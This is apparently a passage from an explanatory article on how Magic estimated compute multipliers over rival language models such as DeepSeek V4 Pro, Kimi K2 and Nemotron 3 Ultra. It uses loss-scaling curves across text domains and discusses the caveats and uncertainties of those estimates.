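The company calculated its multipliers in four steps:

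1. It trained a series of its own models with increasing compute, from roughly 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and measured their loss in bits per byte, which allows for differences in how models split text into tokens.
2. It fitted a curve to these results that gives the loss for any amount of compute.
3. It measured a rival base model's loss on the same text and read off how much compute its own recipe would need to equal it.
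4. It divided the rival's training compute, 6ND, by that amount.

V4 Pro had a loss of 0.202 on private computer code. Magic's curve reaches that loss at about 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP. V4 Pro's training compute, 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is about 48 times as much.

| Text | Multiplier against DeepSeek V4 Pro | Against Kimi K2 | Against Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on maths problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |
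| Computer science papers | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Engineering papers | 48 | 49 | 38 |
| Physics papers | 29 | 29 | 24 |
| Mathematics papers | 21 | 16 | 22 |

These multipliers also give an estimate of Nemotron 3 Ultra's compute. On engineering papers, the losses and multipliers for the two DeepSeek models imply that Magic would need about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP to match Nemotron. Multiplying by 38 gives 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a model with 55 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens. The other collections of papers give almost the same answer.

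As precautions, Magic removed test documents that shared a stretch of 96 characters with its training data and extracted the test text with different software from that used in training. The inference company Fireworks checked the rivals' results. Magic also trained a model with about ten times more compute, still less than a quarter of V4 Pro's, and this model had a lower loss than every rival on all the collections in the table. That result doesn't depend on a fitted curve, so a large saving in compute on this kind of text looks real.

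The size of the saving is much less certain, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a loss of 0.206 on the private code, only 2% higher than Pro's. On Magic's curve, closing that gap takes 2.3 times as much compute. Some of the code came from Magic's own codebase, and the rest from other startups. If Magic's training data suited this code slightly better than DeepSeek's did, and that lowered Magic's loss by 2%, the multiplier would more than double.

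The maths results show how much the choice of text matters. V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra used similar amounts of compute, but the multiplier is 127 for V4 Pro and 15 for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Magic had generated the maths solutions with Kimi K3 and kept the correct ones. A base model pretrained on many such solutions would predict them well, whatever its general ability, and Nvidia may have included more of them than DeepSeek did. The multiplier also falls from 120 on computer science papers to 21 on mathematics papers, which fits a company that chose its data for coding and AI research.

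Magic measured 167 domains, including some that it deliberately gives less priority, such as local news, sport and facts about notable people. A model trained with a recipe that saves compute by using less of it on such facts should do worse on tests of them. Artificial Analysis includes general factual knowledge in its Intelligence Index, and most developers of general-purpose models need their models to have it.

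Even in a favoured domain, lower loss doesn't always mean a higher score. Loss is an average over every byte of a text, and most of those bytes don't affect whether an answer is right. Llama 3.1 405B had slightly lower loss than DeepSeek-V3 on the Pile but scored lower on most benchmarks. Reinforcement learning can then widen or reverse a difference between base models.

Moonshot reports that Kimi K3's pretraining recipe reaches Kimi K2's validation loss with 2.5 times less compute, which it attributes jointly to changes in architecture, data and training. Magic reports a compute multiplier of 31 over Kimi K2 on private code. Dividing the two figures would put Magic's lead over Kimi K3's recipe at about 12-fold, but this is only a rough guide because they were measured on different text. Magic says its gain is the product of tens of separate changes, and it found that many ideas that improve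 tiny models don't improve large ones.
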